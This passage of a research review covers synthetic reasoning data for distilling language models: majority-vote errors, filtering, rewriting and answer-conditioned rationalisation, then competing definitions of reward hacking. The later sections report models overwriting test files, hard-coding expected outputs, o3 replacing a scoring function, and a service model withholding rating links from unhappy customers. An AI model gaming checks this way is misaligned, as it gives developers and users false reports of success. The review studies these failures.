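The error survives 0.9% of the time for $e=0.1$ but 68% of the time for $e=0.6$. With 25 paths and a majority rule, it almost never survives for $e=0.1$ but survives 85% of the time for $e=0.6$. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can amplify an error that many paths share, and say that sampling more paths reduces the problem. In this calculation, more paths help only if the error occurs in less than half of them.

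Probability has the same weakness. The share of paths that contain a step estimates how likely the teacher is to write it, so a mistake the teacher makes often will tend to score well on both agreement and $R^*$. Using the two together therefore adds little independent evidence. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

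For final answers, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) expresses the problem as a margin,

$$\Delta_x=p_x(y)-\max_{a\ne y}p_x(a),$$

the probability of the right answer $y$ minus that of the most common wrong answer. If the margin is positive, more votes make the right answer more certain to win. If it is negative, they make the wrong answer more certain to win.

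Negative margins are common on hard problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes over 64 attempts with single attempts on graduate-level science questions. According to Althoubi's summary, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. In the extreme case, the model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in all 15 random samples, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error.

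Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the rate from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion. The rate rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, though many of the differences were uncertain. With reasoning, the models were also usually wrong on fewer problems, so voting remained about as useful overall. But on the problems they still usually got wrong, agreement was weaker evidence of a right answer.

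Training a model on its own majority answers can reinforce the wrong ones. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model this way on questions about charts, without reference answers. The training further entrenched the model's wrong answers on chart types where the majority was already wrong, notably scatter plots.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more favourable account of training on majority answers. In five models, errors in the majority answers pushed the parameters in different directions on different problems and largely cancelled out over a batch. Each reinforcement learning update was therefore almost the same as it would have been with the true answers, though training on the true answers still gave a better result over a full run. By this account, a habit that affects many problems, such as including 1001 when counting numbers below 1000,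 would do more harm than a mistake peculiar to one problem, which does little.

These studies all examine final answers, and a developer with reference answers can discard the wrong ones. The remaining risk is that many paths reach the right answer through the same false step, which neither an answer check nor agreement between paths would catch.

A learned judge can catch such a step if it doesn't share the teacher's mistake, but it also makes its own mistakes and accepts some flawed paths. Choosing the path with the highest score makes this worse. If 5% of the teacher's correct-answer paths contain a flaw that makes the judge score them above all others, a random choice would pick such a path 5% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring path would pick one 40% of the time from ten paths, and 92% of the time from fifty. Rejecting paths below a threshold and then choosing at random avoids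 this increase, though it still lets the flawed paths through.

### Stricter filtering or more data

A stricter filter leaves less data, so the remaining data has to be good enough to make up for the smaller amount. The experiments with $R^*$ and ClawTrack don't test whether it is, because they compare training sets of the same size.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares checking the steps with checking only the final verdict, for a student that learns to check solutions instead of writing them. The teacher wrote step-by-step assessments of solutions. One filter kept an assessment only if its verdicts on the steps matched the reference labels, which left 65,000 examples. The other required only that the final verdict match the correctness of the solution's answer, which left 128,000. The student trained on the smaller set was substantially better at guiding a search for solutions.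 This is strong evidence for checking the steps, but the step filter used reference labels, which developers rarely have.

The error curves of Setlur and colleagues suggest that, for students that solve problems, keeping only a quarter of the data would raise the number of errors by roughly 23% on GSM8K and 7% on the harder MATH. The benefit of a strict filter would have to outweigh that increase. The increase should be smaller if the filter keeps at least one solution for each problem, because Setlur and colleagues found that extra solutions to the same problems soon stopped helping. If the filter removes every solution to the hardest problems, the student gets no training on those problems.

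## Rewriting reasoning paths

Rewriting can keep those problems in the training set, because a model repairs a flawed path instead of discarding it. Unlike choosing and pruning, it also adds new sentences, any of which may be false. Most rewriting methods check only whether the new text still ends in the right answer.

### What an answer check tells about a rewrite

Suppose a second model rewrites the path that reaches 130 through two false counts whose errors cancel (143 − 13), and a filter keeps the rewrite if it ends in 130.

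| What the rewrite does | Its answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects both counts (142 − 12) | 130 | Kept |
| Corrects only the first count (142 − 13) | 129 | Dropped |
| Repeats both false counts in clearer prose (143 − 13) | 130 | Kept |
| Leaves out the counts and states the result | 130 | Kept |

The filter checks only that the rewrite ends in the reference answer, so it can't distinguish the full repair from the polished error or the missing derivation. It also drops the partial repair, even though that has one error fewer than the original. The filter is more useful when the original path has a single error that changed the answer, because a rewrite that keeps that error will usually fail the check.

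### Critique and revision

The simplest way to rewrite a text is to have a model criticise its own work and try again. *Condor* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with general chat data. A model used a collection of more than 8,400 topic tags to write questions, then answered them. It listed the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, suggested improvements, and wrote a new answer that was meant to keep the strengths. The process produced about 200,000 refined examples. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-72B did all the steps.

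Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the original answers and, separately, on the revised ones. On eight chat tests judged by GPT-4o, revision raised the average score from 54.09 to 60.03. On twelve tests of knowledge, maths, code and similar skills, the average fell from 70.50 to 70.00. The largest drop was on HumanEval, from 89.02 to 85.98, or five of its 164 problems. They call these differences minimal, and each one is, but ten of the twelve scores fell.

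Revision seems to have produced answers that a judge prefers without making the student more accurate. This is unsurprising, since the same model wrote the answers and the critiques. With no reference to check against, it could just as well change a true statement as a false one. The paper lists hallucination in the synthetic data as a remaining risk.

### Learning from a failed attempt

A model can write a more specific critique if it has a wrong attempt to compare with a right one. *Learning from Contrasts* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects both with Monte Carlo tree search, which extends partial solutions step by step and explores promising branches more. The search uses a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The method pairs the shortest right path with a wrong one, favouring wrong paths that the search visited often. It also pairs the shortest right path with a longer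 right one.

A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, compares the two paths as wholes and at the first step where their logic diverges. It writes a critique $C$ of what went wrong, then a new solution to the problem $x$, drawing each step $\hat s_t$ from

$$\hat s_t\sim P(\cdot\mid x,\hat s_{<t},C).$$

The critique guides every step, so the result is a new solution and not a patched version of the failed one.

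DeepSeekMath-7B averaged 50.4% on six maths tests after training on 30,000 of these solutions, and 48.3% after training on 590,000 paths from ordinary rejection sampling. The abstract reports a twentyfold reduction in data for 60,000 examples, but 590,000 is about twenty times 30,000. The new method had an advantage in this comparison, because GPT-5-mini wrote its solutions and a much smaller model wrote the others.

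In the ablations, when GPT-5-mini refined the right path without seeing a wrong one, the student scored 47.5%, slightly below the 47.7% it reached with right paths straight from the search. Also showing GPT-5-mini a randomly chosen wrong attempt raised the student's score to 48.3%, and choosing one that the search had visited often raised it to 50.4%. In this experiment, the student gained nothing when a stronger model only reworded right solutions. The improvement came from showing that model a wrong attempt as well, and most of it came from choosing a common one.

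The method keeps a new solution only if its final answer is right. Liu and colleagues write that this "filters out potential hallucinations", but they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that GPT-5-mini may invent the cause of an error. They add that a right answer doesn't guarantee that the new reasoning fits the critique.

### Continuing from the student's own opening

A student model that makes a mistake halfway through a problem may learn more from a correction that starts at the mistake than from a complete solution in the teacher's style. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) begin by having the student attempt each problem five times. They measure how often it fails and how many of its wrong answers match.

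If a student answers the maths problem with 129 four times and the correct 130 once, its error rate is 0.8 and all its errors agree, so the method classes the failure as stubborn. If the four wrong answers all differ, it classes the failure as inconsistent. If the student fails only once or twice, the failure is sporadic. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, gets a different prompt for each type of failure. It addresses a stubborn error from several angles, gives an inconsistent student a complete method, and makes the smallest possible change for a sporadic error.

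The teacher writes five candidates for each problem. Each contains a short reflection on the mistake, the student's text up to its first error, and a continuation to the answer. If no correct opening exists, the continuation starts from scratch. After discarding wrong answers, the method picks the candidate whose first corrective steps the student would find easiest to reproduce. For a kept opening $h$ and a continuation with tokens $c_i$, the score is

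$$\text{BPR}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|}\log p_\theta(c_i\mid x,h,c_{<i}),$$

where $W$ is the first eight sentences of the continuation and $p_\theta$ is the student. Later sentences don't count, because they follow from a context that the teacher has already corrected and would blur the differences between candidates.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Average over five maths tests |
|---|---|
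| Teacher solutions written from the question alone | 75.9% |
| Tailored corrections, chosen at random | 76.6% |
| Tailored corrections, chosen by the whole continuation's probability | 77.3% |
| Tailored corrections, chosen by BPR | 79.0% |
| One minimal-correction prompt for all errors, chosen by BPR | 72.9% |

Surprisingly, always keeping the longest correct opening and changing only the error produced a worse student than ordinary teacher solutions did (bottom row). A correct opening may not lead to an answer, so a student with no workable method probably needs a solution written from scratch more than a local repair.

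The method also depends on the teacher finding the first error. In an audit of 50 corrections for another student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the teacher placed the boundary correctly in 88% of cases. That student's average fell only from 80.0% to 79.7% when the boundaries used for scoring were shifted on 12% of the questions with a kept opening.

The effect on the reasoning could be worse than the effect on the score. If the teacher accepts the student's false count of 143 and never goes back to it, only a continuation that subtracts 13 instead of 12 passes the filter. The filter then selects a second error that cancels the first.

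### Training a model to rewrite

Instead of prompting a strong model, developers can train a rewriter to suit a particular student. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, start with a copy of the student. It reads a problem and a reference solution by DeepSeek-V3, then restates the solution in its own words. Reinforcement learning rewards it with

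$$R=R_{\text{base}}\times P_{\text{align}}\times P_{\text{cheat}}.$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the standard format, 0.5 for a right answer in another format and 0 for a wrong or missing answer. $P_{\text{cheat}}$ is 0 if the text is shorter than a set minimum and 1 otherwise. The middle factor measures fit to the student:

$$P_{\text{align}}=e^{\beta\min(0,\,S-T)},$$

where $S$ adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens to which the original student gives a probability below a threshold, $T$ is a tolerance and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many unlikely tokens therefore mean a low reward. None of the three factors depends on whether the steps are valid, and the rewriter can copy the answer from the reference solution.

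The rewritten data suited small students better. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 55.62% on six tests before fine-tuning, 46.07% after training on DeepSeek-V3's solutions and 58.42% after training on the rewrites. Removing $P_{\text{align}}$, the explicit reward for fit, still gave 56.9%, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on it. The rewriter began as a copy of the student, so it probably wrote in a familiar style even without that reward. Training the student on its own correct solutions gave 56.48%, about two points less than the more elaborate rewriting method. Sun and colleagues tested only two models, both with well under a billion parameters.

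Their example of a successful rewrite shows that the reward can miss a skipped derivation. The problem gives the tangent of one angle of a triangle, $\tfrac{22}{7}$, and says that the altitude from that corner divides the opposite side into lengths of 3 and 17. The original solution writes the tangent in terms of the height $h$, obtains $11h^2-70h-561=0$, solves it and checks the sign. The rewrite mentions the tangent formula, then states "we find that $h = 11$" without deriving it. It then correctly computes the area as 110.

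The rewrite says nothing false, but it omits the equation that produced 11. The paper describes this as removing redundancy while preserving the essential structure. That is fair for a reader who can already solve the equation, but a student that can't solve it learns to state a height at that point without calculating it, much like the version of the maths problem that states 130 without counting anything.

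The paper also offers a theorem that rewriting improves accuracy. Its proof assumes that every rewrite that passes verification is a correct reasoning path, but an answer check can't establish this. The paper acknowledges that its reward doesn't rule out every way of cheating.

### Reasoning written from a known answer

If a model never solves a problem, there is no correct reasoning path to rewrite. STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), a 2022 method, introduced a way around this called rationalisation. It gives the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and trains the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. Rationalisation can supply an example for even the hardest problems, but the reasoning may be made up to justify the answer rather than derive it.

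The hint also weakens the answer check. In the earlier hard problem, 5 of 100 attempts were sound and 3 others reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. If a hint led all 100 to the right answer without making any more of them sound, 95% of the kept paths would be false positives. The true share should be lower because a hint may also help a model find a real derivation, though the pilot test by Ling and colleagues gave no sign that seeing the answer makes the steps sounder.

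In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the harm from giving a model the answer before it writes its reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for the same 935 maths problems twice, once given only the problem and once also given the answer and asked to reach it. The researchers kept only the paths with right answers and fine-tuned the model on each set.

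| Test | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3% | 58.8% |

For the code test, the "answer" was a reference program. The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning, so training on its own ordinary reasoning paths taught it nothing new there, while training on the answer-conditioned paths made it clearly worse. The answer-conditioned paths were usually shorter, but cutting the ordinary paths to the same length barely changed their effect.

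Most of the harm came from the instruction. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7% on MATH-500. With two neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. The harmful paths tended to state the answer early. Lee and colleagues trained a student on the 438 paths that did so within the first fifth of the reasoning, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted the line in each path that first gave the answer, about 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%. An early answer seems to teach the student to commit to a result before working it out.

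Across eight models, the penalty on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points, but there was no penalty on multiple-choice tests. Using the hint only for problems the model had failed, as STaR does, still lowered the score by 4.0 points. The experiments score final answers, so they show that these paths are worse training data but don't show that their steps are false.

Developers have tried to detect or prevent the problem. *HEAL* (2026) looks for steps after which the model suddenly becomes confident of the reference answer, and discards the most suspicious paths, for example the worst 20%. A more obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this can backfire. They measured how far the visible answer steers the writing by

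$$\frac1{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H(\cdot\mid x,R_{<t})-H(\cdot\mid x,a,R_{<t})\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reasoning, $a$ the answer and $H$ the model's uncertainty about the next token. A large value means that knowing the answer makes each next word much easier to predict.

A strong instruction to hide the answer slightly reduced the word overlap between the reasoning and the answer, from 41.9 to 40.5 on a rescaled measure, but raised the steering measure from 47.5 to 52.7. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person told not to think of a white bear, who has to keep the bear in mind to avoid it. Their explanation is a guess, since the measure shows only that dependence increased.

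Their alternative has the model first write an outline of abstract operations, such as planning, inference and checking, without results. The model then fills in the reasoning, still with the answer in view. This lowered the steering measure to 33.3, and student models trained on the data did better. Even so, Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 70.0% before training to 44.2% with the best version of the outline method, and to 33.3% with plain answer-conditioned reasoning. The training questions came from a chat site and included little competition maths, which may explain part of the drop.

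### Backwards reasoning for writing tasks

The objection to working backwards is weaker when there is no hidden result to find. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start with a good story or essay $y$ and its prompt $x$, and search for a plan $z$ that could have led to it:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z \text{PPL}(y\mid x,z).$$

The best plan is the one that gives the finished text the lowest perplexity (PPL), meaning that it makes the text least surprising. A model drafts a plan, writes alternatives for one segment at a time, and keeps whichever version lowers the perplexity most. This produced 20,000 plans. Training the student on the first drafts instead of the refined plans lowered its score from 91.28 to 83.20 on a test of very long texts and from 87.48 to 84.48 on a creative-writing test. Other language models judged both tests.

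The plans are necessarily after-the-fact justifications, because the search had no access to how the original writers worked. Peng and colleagues use nearly the same quantity as a warning sign. One of their measures is the share of a model's surprisal at the answer that the reasoning removes, and a high value suggests that the answer has leaked into the reasoning.

The right reading depends on the task. A student solving the maths problem has to find 130, and reasoning that already assumes this answer gives no practice at finding it. A student writing a story can choose the ending, so a plan that predicts the text well may be a good plan. It could also be a disguised copy of the text, because copying improves the perplexity score even though the prompts discourage it.

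### Deriving each step again

*Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) has the teacher give its own provisional answer and a brief list of steps, either of which may be wrong. In a separate query for each step, the teacher then derives that step from the problem, compares the result with its first attempt and proposes corrections. For example, a teacher asked to explain the answer $x=3$ to $\sqrt{(x-1)^2}=2$ may check it correctly but miss $x=-1$. Deriving the answer again from the equation should give both solutions.

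Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3% on MATH-500 after training on these expanded solutions, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher. It scored 75.3% after training on the teacher's ordinary reasoning and 72.1% after training on explanations of its answers. Across two teachers, two students and four tests, the method beat three published alternatives in 14 of 16 comparisons. The prompts and the number of queries changed together, so some of the gain may come from the extra text rather than the instruction to derive first.

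Yu and colleagues also tested whether reasoning paths should be filtered by their final answers. On GSM8K, adding wrong-answer paths with many valid steps raised students' accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points over right-answer paths alone. Adding wrong-answer paths with few valid steps lowered accuracy. A filter that could check the steps would keep only the helpful wrong-answer paths, whereas an answer check drops them all.

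### What smoother reasoning leaves out

A rewriter that tidies a path may remove the false starts and checks along with the clutter. Sun and colleagues prompted their rewriter to simplify the text and leave out unnecessary steps, and its version of the triangle problem lost the sign check along with the equation. Li, Cao and colleagues had already found that removing phrases such as "wait" lowered their student's score by about three points. Lee and colleagues trained students on answer-conditioned paths, which contained shorter reasoning than ordinary paths, but these students wrote longer reasoning on new problems. They failed to answer within the limit 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for students trained on ordinary paths.

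Adding such phrases back is easy, but it doesn't restore the checking. Wang, Que and colleagues told their model to include phrases like "Hmm" and "wait" in the plans. Leaving out this instruction lowered the student model's score for literature and arts from 70.57 to 62.04, with much smaller losses in most other kinds of writing. The phrases may prompt a student model to consider alternatives, but they were in the training data because the model was told to write them, not because it had found a mistake.

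Zhu and colleagues' method preserves real mistakes more carefully. In 90% of its examples, the input includes the student's failed attempt, and the student learns to write the reflection and the corrected solution. This exposes the student to the error without training it to reproduce it. But a student given a new problem has no failed attempt to work from, and only the remaining 10% of the examples match that situation.

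A better score after rewriting also doesn't show that the student reasons more soundly. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a model before and after distillation on 784 medical questions that both versions answered correctly. Excluding uncertain cases, 22.1% of the reasoning steps were wrong before distillation and 37.5% were wrong after it.

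## What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking also gets past answer checks, but researchers disagree about which false positives deserve the name. Depending on the definition, it is a property of a single solution, a trained model or a pair of scoring rules. Three cases bring out the differences:

- a program for the towns-and-roads problem that doesn't search at all, but replaces the test file with one that always reports success
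- a program that stores the right outputs for the maps in the visible tests
- the solution to the maths problem that reaches 130 through two cancelling errors (143 − 13)

Researchers call the score used in training or filtering the proxy reward. The true reward scores what the designer wanted, and is often impractical to compute. For the two programs, the proxy is passing the visible tests and the true reward is printing the right number for any map. For the maths solution, the proxy is matching the reference answer. The true reward could be the same, or it could also require sound steps, and whether the solution counts as reward hacking usually depends on that choice.

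### An easy solution that defeats the purpose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual informal definition of reward hacking, in which the objective that a designer writes down has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and closes its eyes. Both programs fit this definition. The maths solution fits only if the designer wanted sound reasoning, and even then it fits poorly, because making two mistakes that happen to cancel is not really a strategy.

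*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering. Gaming exploits a reward function that scores bad behavior highly, as the stored answers do. Tampering interferes with the process that computes the reward, as the overwritten tests do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers only tampering. The distinction isn't sharp, since a test file is part of both the agent's surroundings and its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed scoring rules from badly secured environments, and calls the boundary fuzzy.

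### Goodhart's law

Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law among the causes of reward hacking. The law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if an office is usually cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

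*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, taken from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure is an imperfect guide, so picking the highest scores partly picks luck.
- Extremal: strong optimisation reaches unusual cases where the measure and the goal no longer go together.
- Causal: the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising one does nothing for the other. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
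- Adversarial: the agent manipulates the measure.

The cancelling errors look regressional, because a teacher that makes many attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. The stored answers look extremal. Programs that compute their answers usually work if they pass the tests, but a program that is only a list of answers can pass without working. Overwriting the tests is adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial cases out of its analysis because its models were too weak to produce them. By 2025 they were a practical problem. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes how OpenAI's o3 replaced the scoring function for a set of programming problems with one that always reported success.

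How much damage optimisation does depends on the kind of error in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\,m.$$

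If the true value and the error have equal variances, a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, and a score of 6 predicts 3. High scores exaggerate the true value, but a higher score is still better. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, very large errors are common enough that, among the top scores, a higher score tends to mean a lower true value. Exploits resemble these errors because they are rare in ordinary attempts but raise scores enough to dominate the top of the ranking.

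### When a proxy can be hacked

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It concerns policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means the probabilities with which it writes each possible response. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

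$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Suppose there are three policies for the towns-and-roads problem:

| Policy | Proxy reward (passes the visible tests) | True reward (works on any map) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Good search | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Stored answers | 1.00 | 0.00 |

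Going from the weak search to the good one raises both the proxy and the true reward, but going from the good search to stored answers raises the proxy by 0.30 and lowers the true reward by 0.65. This pair of rewards is therefore hackable. It would be unhackable if the stored-answers policy were impossible.

The main theorem shows that two reward functions are almost never unhackable when policies can vary freely. It applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations around some policy, such as the set of all policies that give every action a nonzero probability. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

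For example, suppose a different proxy gives the good search 1 and the other two policies 0. This proxy is unhackable among the three policies, because it scores two of them equally but never reverses the true order of any pair. Now add a policy that mixes two of them, storing the answers 90% of the time and writing the good search 10% of the time. The proxy becomes hackable, because the mixed policy has a higher proxy reward than the weak search (0.1 against 0) but a much lower true reward (0.065 against 0.35).

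Considering only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without matching the true ranking, provided the policies differ in more than one direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this last condition, which had been missing. If there are only two policies and their true values differ, any proxy that separates them ranks them either correctly or backwards.

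The definition is deliberately strict. It counts pairs as hackable if the proxy overlooks a better policy, even if training would never find that policy. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy is good or bad.

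Either cheating program shows that the visible tests are hackable, as long as honest programs sometimes fail those tests. The maths solution doesn't show that the answer check is hackable if only the answer counts, because the two rewards are then the same. If the steps count too, the check is hackable, because a teacher that always reached 130 through errors that cancelled out would score higher on it than one that reasoned soundly but made a mistake in a fifth of its attempts.

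### Doing worse than the starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of reward hacking that describes what optimisation does in practice. They argue that such a definition must exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They also argue that it must set a threshold for how bad the outcome has to be, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hack.

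They get both from a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, meaning ordinary behavior before the optimisation. A proxy $\tilde R$ is reasonable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy ends up with

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R).$$

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in normal traffic. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other cars waiting indefinitely. Its true reward, based on total commute time, was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. The true reward also fell below the base policy's in their four other environments.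 They prove that keeping the trained policy's behavior close enough to the base policy's prevents this, and that the behavior can differ more when the proxy and the true reward are more strongly correlated.

For the towns-and-roads problem, suppose that out of 100 programs by the base policy, 60 work and pass the tests, 10 pass because the tests miss a bug, and 30 fail. The correlation between passing and working is

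$$r=\frac{0.60-0.70\times0.60}{\sqrt{0.70\times0.30\times0.60\times0.40}}\approx0.80,$$

so the tests are a reasonable proxy. Suppose training then produces a model that writes a working program half the time and stores the answers the other half. It passes every test, but its true reward has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, so it is reward hacking. If it instead wrote a working program 75% of the time and stored the answers in the other 25%, it would not be, because its true reward would have risen to 0.75. Yet a quarter of the programs it contributed to a training set would be cheats.

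The choice of base policy also affects what counts as reward hacking. When developers train a chatbot on a learned estimate of human preferences, the natural base policy is the model after SFT. If that model has already learned to store answers from its training data, it sets a lower threshold, and the chatbot could keep cheating at the same rate without counting as a reward hacker.

### Passing the check and failing the task

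Experiments on language models mostly use a simpler rule that applies to one attempt at a time. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines reward hacking as an attempt with

$$\tilde R=1\quad\text{and}\quad R=0.$$

The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, a second file contains the test, and it can edit both. The proxy is whether the test reports success, and the true reward is based on an independent check of the arithmetic. Both cheating programs meet this definition. Overwriting the tests while also writing a working program would not meet it, because $R$ would be 1.

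*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task but measures hacking by the difference between the two rewards. For yes-or-no rewards, the average difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]-\mathbb{E}[R]=P(\tilde R=1,R=0)-P(\tilde R=0,R=1).$$

This difference equals the share of hacks only if the check never rejects good work. If a test suite wrongly accepted 10 programs in 100 and wrongly rejected 10 others, the difference would be zero.

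*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a much broader definition, under which reward hacking occurs if the proxy reward greatly exceeds the true reward for even one action in one situation. Almost every imperfect check meets this condition, even if no model ever takes that action.

The per-attempt rule doesn't distinguish cheating from mistakes. The 10 buggy programs that passed in the traffic-free example above have $\tilde R=1$ and $R=0$, just like the stored answers. *Countdown-Code* largely avoids this problem by using a task in which passing without solving the puzzle requires tampering. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead calls a response a hack if it earns the proxy reward only while a known loophole exists. In one of its experiments, the loophole is a hint that contains the answer, and the researchers replace it with a wrong hint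 to see whether the model fails. A developer could test a program similarly by replacing the visible maps with others of the same kind. The stored answers would fail, while a program with a rare bug would probably still pass.

*Countdown-Code* says answer-matching in mathematics leaves no loophole, because the proxy and the true objective nearly coincide. That is true if only the answer counts. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They include fabricated reasoning in their survey because checking the answer doesn't distinguish it from a valid proof. By their account, the path through 143 and 13 exploits the same kind of weakness in checking as the two programs do.

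### Cheating without a reward

Current usage is often broader still and doesn't require a reward. METR uses "reward hacking" for any way models cheat on tasks, though it notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It treats the cheating as evidence of what earlier training rewarded. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) requires only that an action be unintended and score highly on some evaluation. In one of the paper's tests, a customer-service model counts as gaming if it withholds the link for rating its work more often from angry customers than from satisfied ones.

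The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that this usage merges two phenomena, misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model earns a high reward from its training reward function by behaving in ways its developers didn't want. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, whatever the cause. Overwriting tests and storing answers are task gaming. They are also misspecified-reward exploitation if reinforcement learning rewarded them, but it's impossible to tell from the output alone whether it did.

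Flawed rewards and cheating can occur separately. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how OpenAI trained a model for a "Nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and later models picked up the habit when OpenAI fine-tuned them on its outputs. A flawed reward had therefore affected later models through synthetic data, though the behaviour was not cheating on a task. Conversely, Rogero cites experiments in which models learned to cheat from documents about reward hacking, without any reward for cheating.

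The broad usage also covers attempts that earn nothing. On one METR task, the agent often wrongly assumed that its files contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but acknowledged that the label was debatable. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, avoids the ambiguity by separating suspicious attempts, exploits and successful exploits, of which only the last would pass an outcome filter.

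### Intent and related failures

An honest error and a hack can produce the same program, so separating them requires evidence about why the model wrote it. METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" all ten times, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares models that hack with a child who has heard the rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but still puts a large disk on a small one. It argues that models act more deliberately than the child, because they acknowledge the rules in their reasoning and because a model that cheats once almost always cheats again. The first reason is stronger, since a model that misunderstood the rules would also repeat its mistake.

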